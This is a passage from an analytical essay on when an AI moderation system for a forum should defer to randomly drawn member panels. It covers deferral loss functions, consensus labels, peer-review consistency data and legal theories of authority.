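*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach further. For each image, the system can let the AI decide, hand the case to a particular expert, or combine the AI's answer with that expert's. In training, it scores each option against a consensus label, using a formula close to Mozannar and Sontag's but with the consensus in place of y. A program called CROWDLAB produces the consensus from the experts' labels and the AI classifier's own predictions, and the system discards images on which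 CROWDLAB's confidence is 0.5 or less. The AI is therefore scored partly against its own predictions. If the classifier has learned the experts' shared bias, its predictions reinforce that bias in the consensus.

The system did better than its competitors on all seven benchmarks. On one set of medical images labelled by three pathologists, it scored 88.9 on a measure that averages accuracy over different workloads, against 87.9 for the next best method. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the pathologists were 88%, 91% and 99% accurate, which they could know only from reference labels. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) describes a system that adapts to people who weren't in its training data. Like Zhang's system, it can learn from consensus labels, but each new user first labels some examples with known answers, and the final test uses known answers too. These experiments are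 good evidence that consensus labels can replace true labels in training when the annotators' errors mostly cancel out, but checking the results required true labels, which the forum doesn't have.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, are more selective about when to trust experts. Their main application is a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports deserve a home visit. The county's model predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. Removal is only part of what the workers care about, since many children at risk can be helped without it.

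Only one worker assesses each call, so nobody can measure agreement directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the workers' decisions and select the calls where its confidence is at least 95%. They also check that the prediction doesn't depend on the habits of one or two workers. They use the workers' decision as the label if a call passes both tests, and the observed outcome otherwise. On 46,544 reports, a model trained on these mixed labels was better than one trained only on outcomes at finding families who later received services or whose reports investigators confirmed. It was about as good at predicting removals.

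They also propose a deferral version, in which the AI defers on cases where it predicts the experts will agree and specialises in the rest. This is the reverse of deferring when experts are likely to disagree, and it makes sense if agreement is a sign of knowledge.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say this assumption "cannot be tested" with records of human decisions. They simulated what happens when it fails, using real emergency-room data and 20 invented experts who decide which patients need priority. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't; guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on outcomes alone scored 0.795. When every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the mixed-label model still scored 0.807, because the experts' decisions about women weren't uniform enough to count as consistent. When every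 expert turned away all women, the score fell to 0.602. The method therefore learns a prejudice that all the experts apply every time, though it can filter out one that they apply unevenly.

One suggested warning sign is that the mixed labels sharply change how often the model selects members of some group. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased simulations. A large shift doesn't prove the mixed labels are biased, because the original outcomes may have been the biased ones, so someone who knows enough about the subject still has to decide which are.

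### Correcting an expert when the outcome is visible

Shared bias is much less of a problem when the true outcome is later known. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (October 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high a temperature. An ordinary deferral system would score the model as inaccurate and might never consult it. The paper's system learns to correct the bias. Before paying for a forecast, it chooses an expert and fixes a formula for adjusting the expert's answer, based on how far that answer is from the system's own prediction. On four test streams, it had lower total costs, including fees, than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged.

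The system can learn the correction because it receives the actual outcome in every round, whether or not it consulted anyone. If all the available experts' estimates were 3 degrees too high, comparing them with the thermometer reading would show the error. Dawid and Skene's method would instead count the experts' agreement as evidence that they were right.

The paper also assumes that obtaining an answer doesn't change the outcome, just as a forecast doesn't change the weather. A panel's opinion on whether messages are genuine meets this condition, since the vote can't alter who wrote them. The condition fails if the panel is deciding what belongs on the forum and its verdict determines the right answer. There is then no outcome to observe until the panel votes, and an AI that "corrected" the verdict would be overruling the panel.

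### The same votes on a different question

The consensus methods don't fail visibly in this way. For example, the same five raters might judge whether each post should stay on the forum instead of whether its messages are genuine. A, B and C don't want accusations from new accounts, but D and E don't mind them. All five want to remove 40 of the posts and keep another 40, and they vote 3 to 2 to remove the remaining 20.

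Dawid and Skene's method uses only the votes, so it again estimates no errors for A, B and C, and a 20% error rate for D and E. These estimates were false on the question of forgery. Here, if the forum recognises no standard beyond the panel's decision, they are neither true nor false as error rates. D and E were outvoted on 20% of the posts without having misread any, and counting the votes is enough to find that figure.

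A panel with two members like A and three like D would keep the 20 disputed posts. The two panels' disagreement about what belongs on the forum doesn't show that either is wrong. If they were judging whether the posts are genuine, one of them would have to be wrong.

The panel would have a real error rate on such questions if the members saw it only as an easier way to find out what most of them want. If 60% of members favour removing a post, the error rate is 25%, as in Condorcet's calculation, although the 60% is now a share of opinion instead of a level of skill. Because the panelists are drawn at random, their votes are practically independent, at least until they start talking to each other. The forum could check the panel's result by polling all members.

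Without a standard like that, the formulas still produce numbers. Spencer's formula would give an accuracy of 87% to two friends who agree about films 77% of the time. If the forum's founder agreed with its panels on 77% of posts, the formula would give the panels an error rate of 13%. That figure would reflect only how often the panels and the founder have the same taste, but a designer who put it into the deferral loss would let an AI with an estimated error of 10% decide posts instead of the panel.

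## What does the loss become when the verdict is the label?

When the panel's verdict V is the only standard for what belongs on the forum, the designer can replace the true label y with V in the deferral loss. Since the panel is also the expert, V replaces the expert's answer m as well.

### One verdict in two places

With both replacements, the loss of Mozannar and Sontag becomes

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ V} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{V ≠ V} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

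The second term now compares V with itself, so it is zero on every post, and the system can incur a loss only when it acts. If it defers on every post, its total loss is zero, and no classifier can improve on that.

The optimal rule also has the AI defer, because the probability that the expert matches the label is now 1. Even if the AI is 99.9% sure that the panel would keep a post, it convenes the panel.

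Sending every post to the panel is optimal under this loss. The panel's verdict is correct by definition and the loss doesn't count the panel's time, so the forum can't reduce the loss by deciding without it. In the clinic, the AI was given some scans because it read them better than the expert did, but it can't judge a post better than the panel whose verdict is the label.

The result depends on the verdict being the standard. On a question of fact, such as whether messages are forged, replacing y with the verdict V would only hide the panel's mistakes.

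Training gives the same result. The deferral loss is computationally hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Their model gives a probability p to each label and another to deferring, and these add up to 1. The surrogate loss on one example is

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the true label, and the second as it puts more on deferring. At the minimum, the probabilities are

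p(k) = P(Y = k | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x))

p(defer) = P(M = Y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x))

With V as both M and Y, P(M = Y | x) is 1. Deferral therefore gets a probability of one half on every post, and the labels share the other half in proportion to how likely each verdict is. For a post that the panel would keep with 90% probability, the outputs are 0.45 for "keep", 0.05 for "remove" and 0.50 for "defer". No label can get more than 0.50, so the system always defers.

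The model has learned to forecast the panel even though its deferral output is stuck at one half, which a designer might mistake for a bug. Doubling the label outputs recovers the forecast of 90% and 10%, but the loss doesn't reward the model for acting on that forecast.

### Charging for the panel's time

The missing reason is the convening cost c. Adding it gives

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ V} · 1{r(x) = 0} + c · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

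If the AI acts, its expected loss is the mismatch risk, the probability that its decision differs from the panel's verdict. If it defers, the loss is c. So it should defer when

1 − max over k of P(V = k | x) > c

This is Chow's rule from 1970, with the cost of convening the panel as the fixed penalty for a refusal. Madras and colleagues had moved away from a fixed penalty because experts are less accurate on some cases than others. That reason doesn't apply here, because the panel's verdict is the standard for accuracy. The penalty could still vary if some posts take the panel longer than others. *Online Decision Mediation*, by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), likewise treats asking the expert as removing the risk of error in exchange for a fixed penalty.

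In the forum, c is 0.2. If the AI forecasts with 90% confidence that the panel would keep a post, acting has an expected loss of 0.1, so the AI keeps the post. If its confidence is 70%, acting has an expected loss of 0.3, so it convenes the panel. At 80%, the two options have the same expected loss.

Suppose each panel adds 0.2 to the loss and each decision that contradicts the panel adds 1. Out of 1,000 posts, the AI is 90% sure about 800 and 70% sure about 200. Convening a panel for every post would give a loss of 200. If the AI decided every post, it would contradict the panel on about 80 of the easier posts and 60 of the harder ones, for a loss of 140. Under the rule, the AI decides the 800 easier posts and sends the 200 harder ones to a panel. The loss is then 120, with 80 from contradictions and 40 from panels.

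The classifier was only 60% confident about the blurred retinal scan, but it kept the case because the expert was even less reliable. A forum post with a 60% forecast goes to the panel instead, because the panel's verdict is the label.

Training needs a small correction too. Mozannar and Sontag give a more general surrogate that weights each option by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one. In the forum, contradicting the panel costs 1, matching it costs 0 and convening it costs 0.2, so the surrogate becomes

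−log p(V) − 0.8 · log p(defer)

Deferral now gets 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, on every post. On a post with a 90% forecast, "keep" gets 0.9/1.8, or 0.50, so the AI acts. On a post with a 70% forecast, "keep" gets only 0.39, so the AI defers.

They also suggest a simpler correction, which is to multiply the label term by a weight α. Changing α makes deferral more or less attractive, and designers would tune it like any other setting. Here α = 1.25 gives the same 80% threshold. But a designer who tunes α for accuracy alone will get a system that defers on everything, because deferring always matches the verdict.

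Someone in the forum has to choose c, and that choice determines how many posts the members still decide for themselves. If members could vote on their phones and c fell to 0.05, the AI could decide only posts with a forecast of at least 95%. If c were 0.5 or above, the AI would never need the panel for a choice between keeping and removing a post, since even a coin flip matches the verdict half the time.

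### When a second panel would decide differently

The AI may forecast 70% because it has misread the post or doesn't know the members well, even though nearly all of them agree and the outcome is practically certain. A better model would fix that. It may also forecast 70% because the members are divided, so the outcome depends on which 11 of them are drawn. If 58% of all members would vote to keep a post, about 71% of random panels would keep it, and no model could do better without knowing who will be on the panel.

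Take the second kind of post, with round numbers: 70% of panels would keep it and 30% would remove it. An AI that always keeps such posts contradicts a fresh panel 30% of the time. Two fresh panels contradict each other whenever one keeps the post and the other removes it, which happens with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

So the AI matches a panel's verdict more often than a second panel would, unless panels are evenly split. If a share q of panels, more than half, would return the likelier verdict, the AI's mismatch risk is 1 − q. Two panels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is larger because 2q is more than 1. For a post that splits panels 90/10, the AI's risk is 10% and the chance that two panels disagree is 18%.

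The AI can match a panel's verdict more often than a second panel would, but this follows from arithmetic alone and is not a reason to replace the panel. If a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right on 70% of tosses without any special insight into coins, while a second coin with the same weight matches the first on only 58%. The comparison is useful mainly as a benchmark. An AI that contradicts panels on 30% of 70/30 posts is forecasting as well as anyone can, and its designer shouldn't treat those contradictions as faults to remove.

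The decision to defer also depends heavily on whose verdict serves as the label. Suppose the forum tests its system by holding two panels on every post, using the first as the expert and the second as the label. On a 70/30 post, the first panel matches the second 58% of the time, while the AI matches the second 70% of the time. Under the original deferral rule, the AI would then never defer, even if panels were free.

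So the same votes from the same members can justify either always deferring or never deferring. Using a second panel's verdict as the label treats the first panel's verdict as a prediction of the second's. That makes sense when researchers score one group of annotators against another, but the forum's rules give authority to the panel it convenes.

### Reviewing the same papers twice

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has twice measured how often its review procedure gives different verdicts on the same paper. The organisers describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). They had about 10% of the 1,678 papers submitted in 2014 reviewed by two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, by hand so that both committees had enough expertise.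 Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report a larger version from 2021. They again duplicated 10% of papers, but randomly split the reviewers and area chairs anew for each one. The committees didn't know that a paper had a duplicate.

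| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The 580 papers in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that those papers could not produce a disagreement, and without them the disagreement rate is 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into replying to the committee that already liked their paper, and in 50 cases they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. This may have distorted the results somewhat.

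About half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated its review process. That figure surprised many researchers, although the organisers had predicted overall disagreement of 25% and 20%.

A program can match a procedure better than the procedure matches itself, either because it forecasts well or just because one outcome is common. The two committees in 2021 accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. A program that rejected every paper without reading it would be no use to a conference, but it would have disagreed with a committee 22.7% of the time on average, slightly less often than the other committee did.

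The organisers asked area chairs and their seniors why the committees had disagreed, and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some of the disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or flawed method that the other had missed.

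Differences in values don't explain all of the variation between committees, because committees also make mistakes, such as overlooking a broken proof. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared individual points from the 2021 reviews and found that only about a third of one committee's points also came up in the other. They also used a language model to check concrete criticisms against the final papers, and it classified 18% of them as clearly refuted. So a good part of the variation seems to come from limited attention and error, and disagreement between two committees doesn't prove that their question has no right answer.

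Agreement doesn't prove that they found one, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly, but for a bad reason. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, find the same problem in a simulation of another conference, ICLR. They define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common, then simulate the way reviewers revise their scores after discussion, but without giving the reviewers any new information. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions may do better, since authors can correct a reviewer's mistake.

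The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026), which uses language models to revise and evaluate papers, reports that review committees of models disagree with each other less than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when the models come from the same family. Similar models may agree because they share tendencies, so their agreement doesn't show that they would choose the papers a human committee would choose.

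### What should the AI match?

When an AI acts alone on a post, there is no verdict yet for it to consult. If different panels would reach different verdicts on that post, the AI's designer has to choose what counts as a good decision. One option is to match the most likely verdict. Another is to match the distribution of verdicts, by randomly keeping 70% of the posts that 70% of panels would keep. A third is to accept any verdict that a panel could reasonably return, which in the table below means one that at least a fifth of panels would return.

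| Standard | Decision on a 70/30 post | Expected loss, 70/30 post | Expected loss, 90/10 post | Convene the panel if the likelier verdict is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest verdict | keep | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Sampling | keep 7 times in 10 | 0.42 | 0.18 | about 89% |
| Any reasonable verdict | keep or remove | 0 | 0 if it keeps | never |

Matching the most likely verdict produces the fewest contradictions, and minimizing the loss with the convening cost requires it. It also treats like cases alike, so two members who post the same joke get the same result. In the forum, panels are random samples of members, so the verdict that most panels would return is also the one that most members want. On the post that 58% of members would keep, about 29% of panels go against the majority of members, but the AI never does. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of peer review, arguing that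 a paper's true quality would be unobservable even if it existed, and that the realistic aim is the average judgement of all eligible reviewers, which a small committee only estimates.

The drawback of always choosing the likeliest verdict is that a minority that sometimes won now always loses. Suppose 42% of members want to keep a certain kind of political satire. About 29% of panels would keep it, so roughly 290 out of 1,000 such posts would survive. If the AI decided them all by the likeliest verdict, none would. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object to majority-vote labels because they override the labels of minority groups. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that since reviewing committees will make errors in any case, some variation may be good because it can keep one type of paper from losing every time.

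Sampling avoids this by preserving the long-run shares. Gordon and colleagues built a system that comes close to sampling. It models each annotator in a data set, fills a jury with a sample of the modelled annotators, and classifies a post as that jury would. The designer can also choose the make-up of the jury, and the juries that practitioners chose in a field test changed 14% of the classifications. So a designer who wants to match a distribution must first decide whose distribution to match.

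One objection to sampling is that the AI now contradicts a fresh panel as often as another panel would, which is 42% of the time on a 70/30 post. Sampling is also hard to justify to the people affected. When a panel removes a member's satire, 11 people have considered it, but the AI could remove the satire because of a random draw, even though it forecasts that most panels would keep it. Estlund's complaint about coin flips also applies here, although the draw is weighted correctly.

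Deferral also provides the main benefit of sampling, without making the AI's own decisions random. With c at 0.2, an AI that matches the likeliest verdict decides only posts where it gives that verdict at least an 80% chance. The satire goes to real panels, which still keep 29% of it. If the AI's forecasts are accurate, the minority loses at most a 20% chance on any post the AI decides. That can still be a substantial loss, since on 1,000 posts with an 85/15 split, panels would have decided about 150 differently. The forum could reduce this loss by sending some kinds of post to the panel more often.

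Accepting any reasonable verdict fits the way people talk about close cases. When area chairs said that a paper could have gone either way, they meant that neither committee had made a mistake. Area chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that disagreement in 2021 fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when the organisers counted two decisions as consistent if such a move would have made them match.

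However, this standard is a poor rule for when to convene the panel. The most likely verdict always counts as reasonable, so an AI with accurate forecasts never has a reason to convene anyone. The AI also has the most freedom on the posts that divide the members most evenly, because either decision would count as reasonable. Those are arguably the posts a forum wants a panel for. The standard is better suited to judging a decision afterwards. For example, if the AI kept a post that 30% of panels would have removed, nobody needs to look for a malfunction.

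For the forum, matching the most likely verdict is the best of the three options, as long as the panel still hears the close cases. The argument for it is weaker when the AI decides nearly everything, because the same minority then loses every time, with no panel to give it a chance.

### Is there a verdict to match?

All of this assumes that a vote nobody held would have had a definite result for the AI to match. A well-known legal objection to that assumption comes from *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993). The judge in a murder trial had given the jury an unconstitutional definition of reasonable doubt, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the conviction could stand if a properly instructed jury would have convicted anyway. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that there had been no valid verdict, so it was "utterly meaningless" to ask whether the same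 verdict would have followed without the error.

Read literally, this would leave mismatch risk undefined, as expert error was. But in the same passage Scalia allows that an appeals court might conclude that a jury would surely have found the defendant guilty. He objects that this isn't enough, because the Constitution requires an actual jury finding. His objection is about who has the authority to convict, and it is compatible with there being a fact about what a jury would have done.

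American courts ask about unheld verdicts all the time. When a defence lawyer performs badly or a prosecutor hides evidence, the test is whether there is a reasonable probability that the trial would otherwise have ended differently. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, proposes to estimate that probability in four steps:

1. Survey people who could serve on the jury, and find what share would vote to convict on the evidence.
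2. Work out how likely each possible first vote is on a jury drawn from them.
3. For each first vote, use a model of deliberation to find the probability of a conviction. In the model, jurors change sides one at a time, and a larger faction attracts more of them.
4. Combine the results into one probability.

In his model, a jury of 12 convicts about 50% of the time if it starts at 7 to 5 for guilt, 28% if it starts at 6 to 6, and 96% if it starts at 10 to 2. He applies the method to an experiment from the 1960s, in which 76% of jurors would have convicted a man under one legal definition of insanity and 64% under another. If the juries are drawn at random, his formula and table give conviction rates of about 83% and 62%, so a 12-point difference among jurors becomes a difference of about 21 points among juries.

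These are probabilities, and for a divided forum probably nothing more definite exists. If nobody has drawn the 11 members, there is no fact about which verdict the panel would have returned on a 70/30 post, just as there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. There can still be a fact about the 70%, which is the only number the deferral rule and all three standards require. On a 99/1 post the distinction hardly matters, because almost any panel would return the same verdict.

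Even the 70% figure is well defined only if the procedure is. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries on similar cases, giving members new pseudonyms so that they wouldn't know they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened their initial majority. Combining the members' views without discussion was less consistent. Forum panels that talk for an hour may therefore split 85/15 over a post that would split them 70/30 if they voted at once. With c at 0.2, the AI would decide the post alone in the first case and convene the panel in the second. Unless the forum's rules specify how long a panel talks before it votes, the designer can't say which forecast is correct.

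## Is a correctly predicted verdict as good as a verdict actually given?

Suppose the forum has fixed how long its panels talk, and the AI forecasts their verdicts as well as anyone could. A member posts a long complaint about the moderators. The AI is 95% sure that a panel would keep the complaint, so it keeps the complaint without asking one. Under the loss with a convening cost, this is the better choice, because the 0.05 risk of a mismatch is less than the convening cost of 0.2. If the forecast is right, the AI's decision adds no loss, so by this measure a vote would only have wasted the panel's time. But Justice Scalia's point in *Sullivan*, that a defendant is entitled to an actual jury finding, suggests that the loss leaves something out.

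### Prophecies of what the courts will do

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, described law as a matter of prediction in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He told an audience of future lawyers that clients pay lawyers because they want to know when the courts will turn the power of the state against them. To see the law clearly, he argued, a lawyer should look at it as a bad man would. Such a man cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he only wants to know how the courts are likely to rule. Holmes largely agreed with him, and said that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

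A good prediction of the panel's verdict is enough for a forum member who is wondering whether to post a risky joke.

The prediction theory of law doesn't suit the panel. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart accepts that predictions matter in law, and that where a rule is unclear a lawyer often has nothing better to offer. But he points out that the theory can apply at most to private people and their advisers, because a judge deciding a case is not trying to guess what she will decide. In a line that the legal philosopher John Finnis quotes, Hart wrote that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision". We can also predict courts only because judges accept rules, just as we can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally only because chess players accept a rule about bishops.

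The forum's 11 panelists have no rule for deciding what belongs on the forum, but they vote on their own opinions rather than predicting the verdict. If they all tried only to vote with the majority, the result wouldn't reflect anyone's opinion. Something similar could happen if the AI showed panelists its 95% forecast before they voted and most of them followed it, because the AI would then be forecasting votes that copied its forecast.

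Hart also imagines people who understand decisions and predictions of decisions but have no concept of a rule. They couldn't tell a court's decision from anyone else's, because a court's authority comes from a rule that gives certain people the power to decide. The forum has a rule that gives this power to its panels. An AI that announces "a panel would keep this" may be right, but its announcement isn't official, just as a cricket player's opinion about the score isn't.

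This shows that a forecast isn't a verdict, but it doesn't show that acting on a forecast makes anyone worse off. The forum's rules also allow the AI to keep and remove posts, so its decisions have some authority. The remaining question is what difference it makes to the members whether they or the AI decided, if the result is the same.

Members may regard a predicted verdict differently from one a panel gave. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) explains that, for Hart, people who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise others who break it, and regard such criticism as legitimate. They needn't think the rule morally good, and a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. The bad man follows the same rules without accepting any of them. Similarly, a member whose post is removed could treat the decision as settled or repost as soon as nobody is watching. If members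 accept panels' decisions more readily than the AI's, the forum loses some of that acceptance each time the AI decides alone, even when it decides as a panel would have.

### Do losers care who decided?

Classic research on procedural fairness suggests that people care how a decision is made. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago. Those who thought the police and courts followed fair procedures were more likely to see them as legitimate. In an experiment published the same year, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some never. Students who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time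 did.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) agree that people value fair procedures but dispute how much these help governments. They found that whether people accept a policy decision depends much more on whether they like the outcome. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports a similar pattern in two survey experiments, in which people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who didn't.

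However, a correctly predicted verdict has the same winners and losers as the vote it replaces, so even a large effect of outcomes is the same for both, and only the effect of the procedure can differ. Even a small procedural effect could decide whether the forum should spend 0.2 on a panel.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) reports the experiment closest to the forum's situation. Facebook users in the United States saw moderation decisions that were randomly described as made by one of four sources: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts, or a jury of users. They rated the expert panels as more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. This counts against assuming that forum members will always prefer a jury of their peers to software. However, the Facebook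 users could not help choose these juries or sit on them, whereas any forum member may be drawn for a panel.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent, the political science term for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. They had 181 crowd workers vote on three proposals, one of which was to raise the US minimum wage to $30 an hour. They then showed each person simulated results that always went against that person's vote.

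The experiment varied whether participants had earlier given an AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions, and whether they saw a chart before the result. About half had given the interview, and about half saw the chart. The chart placed other participants by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw it could click on people in it to hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

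The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by a less certain 0.34 (p = 0.06). Support for the policies didn't measurably change, so the chart seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading people of the policies. The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also weakened the chart's effect on trust, from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have taken losing harder.

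In follow-up interviews, participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions but not to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. This is some evidence that bypassing the vote has a downside, but it rests only on what people said they wanted. The model's predictions matched participants' stated positions 82% of the time, but everyone in the experiment voted, and nobody was told that a model had decided in the voters' place. A direct test would give two groups the same unwelcome result, tell one that a panel had voted for it and the other that an accurate model had predicted a panel would, and compare how readily each group accepted it.

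The experiment also shows why acceptance is an imperfect measure of authority. To make the simulated results believable, the researchers chose which participants appeared in the chart. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. The chart raised people's trust in results that the researchers had fixed beforehand. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but a forum's operator could use the same technique to make members content with decisions they had no part in.

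### Why not let the AI read the collective will?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, consider replacing votes altogether. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who will govern. The argument for such a machine is that voting is a crude way to find out what people want. A ballot records almost nothing about a voter's reasons, and the winner can depend on how officials count. Their example has seven voters and three candidates:

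| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Candidate a has the most first choices, but b wins by 9 points to 8 if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. If elections reflect voters' preferences this imperfectly, a system with detailed input from everyone might reflect them better.

Revel and Pénigaud reply that a vote makes people's equality visible. Each person casts one vote, everyone knows the rule, and everyone knows that the others know it. Hardly anyone can check how a language model weighs what people tell it, so they doubt that people can give informed consent to its conclusions. They also argue that nobody can hold a model to account, since it can produce plausible justifications for almost any decision, none of which binds it. If people believe a system is wiser than they are,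 they may feel unqualified to contradict it. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI to show a group what its members think, but not to make binding decisions.

Some of these objections don't apply to the forum's AI. The example of the seven voters is a problem for an AI meant to identify the will of the people, because the voters' preferences don't determine a winner until someone chooses a counting rule. The forum has already chosen one, and with only two options, keep or remove, both ways of counting give the same result. Its AI only predicts that a panel of 11 would probably keep a post, and later panels' verdicts can show that such predictions are wrong. The panel isn't very accountable either, since its members are volunteers whose role ends once they vote.

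The objection about control is harder to answer. When a panel meets, 11 people can change the result. When the AI decides from a forecast, members affect the result only through votes that they or others cast earlier, on other posts. A member who disliked political satire last year but now enjoys it can't tell the AI so by voting. If many members change their minds at once, the AI will keep enforcing their old opinion until enough panels have met to correct its forecasts.

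The best case for acting on forecasts starts with the fact that a panel can't hear everything. A forum with 1,000 new posts a day would need 11,000 votes a day. If panels can't cast them, someone else will decide most posts, perhaps the founder or an opinionated moderator. An AI that does what a panel would probably do gives the members more influence than either would. A forecast could also reflect the views of people who never serve. In citizens' assemblies, for example, typically only 8 to 13% of those invited accept, according to Revel and Pénigaud. And if the members themselves voted to give the AI this job, its decisions rest on their authority.

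This is convincing for posts that no panel would have heard. It is weaker for a post that a panel could hear at a cost of 0.2, because the AI would then be replacing a panel's vote rather than a moderator's decision.

### Adding an authority cost

A designer can include this consideration as an authority cost, u, which is the loss from deciding without the panel even when the AI decides as the panel would have. The panel needs an extra term too, because its procedure can go wrong. Let N be the event that a panel is invalid, and d the cost when that happens. The loss becomes

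L(h, r) = E[ (1{h(x) ≠ V} + u(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + (c + d · 1{N}) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where V is now the verdict of a valid panel. This formula is an original construction that extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss. It doesn't come from the deferral literature, and no experiment has tested it. The AI should convene the panel when

mismatch risk + u(x) > c + d · P(N | x)

For the complaint about the moderators, the mismatch risk is 0.05. With no authority cost and no risk of an invalid panel, acting costs 0.05 and convening the panel costs 0.2, so the AI acts. If the authority cost is 0.2, acting costs 0.25, so the AI convenes the panel even though it is still 95% sure of the verdict.

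An authority cost of 0.2 means that members consider five decisions made without a panel as bad as one that contradicts a panel, when a panel would have made the same five decisions. The authority cost is presumably close to zero for obvious spam, because few members want a say in it. It is plausibly higher for a complaint about the moderators, because the AI does the moderators' work and isn't a neutral party.

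The required confidence rises quickly as u approaches the cost of a panel:

| Authority cost | Lowest forecast at which the AI may act alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 100% |
| more than 0.20 | never |

Once the authority cost exceeds the cost of a panel, the forecast no longer affects the decision. A better model can reduce mismatch risk to zero, but it can't reduce u. If c fell to 0.05, most posts would go to a panel even if the authority cost were small.

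We can't estimate u from the existing experiments, because they report effects in standard deviations on questionnaires, which can't be converted into contradicted verdicts. The forum could ask its members directly how many contradicted verdicts they would tolerate to have a panel decide a certain kind of post. It would have to tell them to assume that the AI always matches the panel. Otherwise their answers would include annoyance at wrong decisions, which the loss already counts.

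### What is left of expert error

The invalidity term takes the place of expert error in the clinic. The verdict of a forum panel can't be incorrect if the members recognise no other standard, but Rawls's proviso that the procedure must be properly followed still applies. For example, only eight of the 11 panelists may have voted, or the software that draws the panel may have skipped everyone who joined before 2020. A company may have paid three panelists to remove a bad review, or someone may have given the panel a doctored screenshot.

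These questions have a ground truth, unlike the question of what belongs on the forum. Whether the company paid the panelists, for example, doesn't depend on what the panel decided. An AI may also be better than people at spotting some of these faults, such as duplicate accounts. If it finds one, the natural remedy is to draw a new panel. The old verdict no longer counts, but that doesn't give the AI any new right to decide on its own whether the post belongs.

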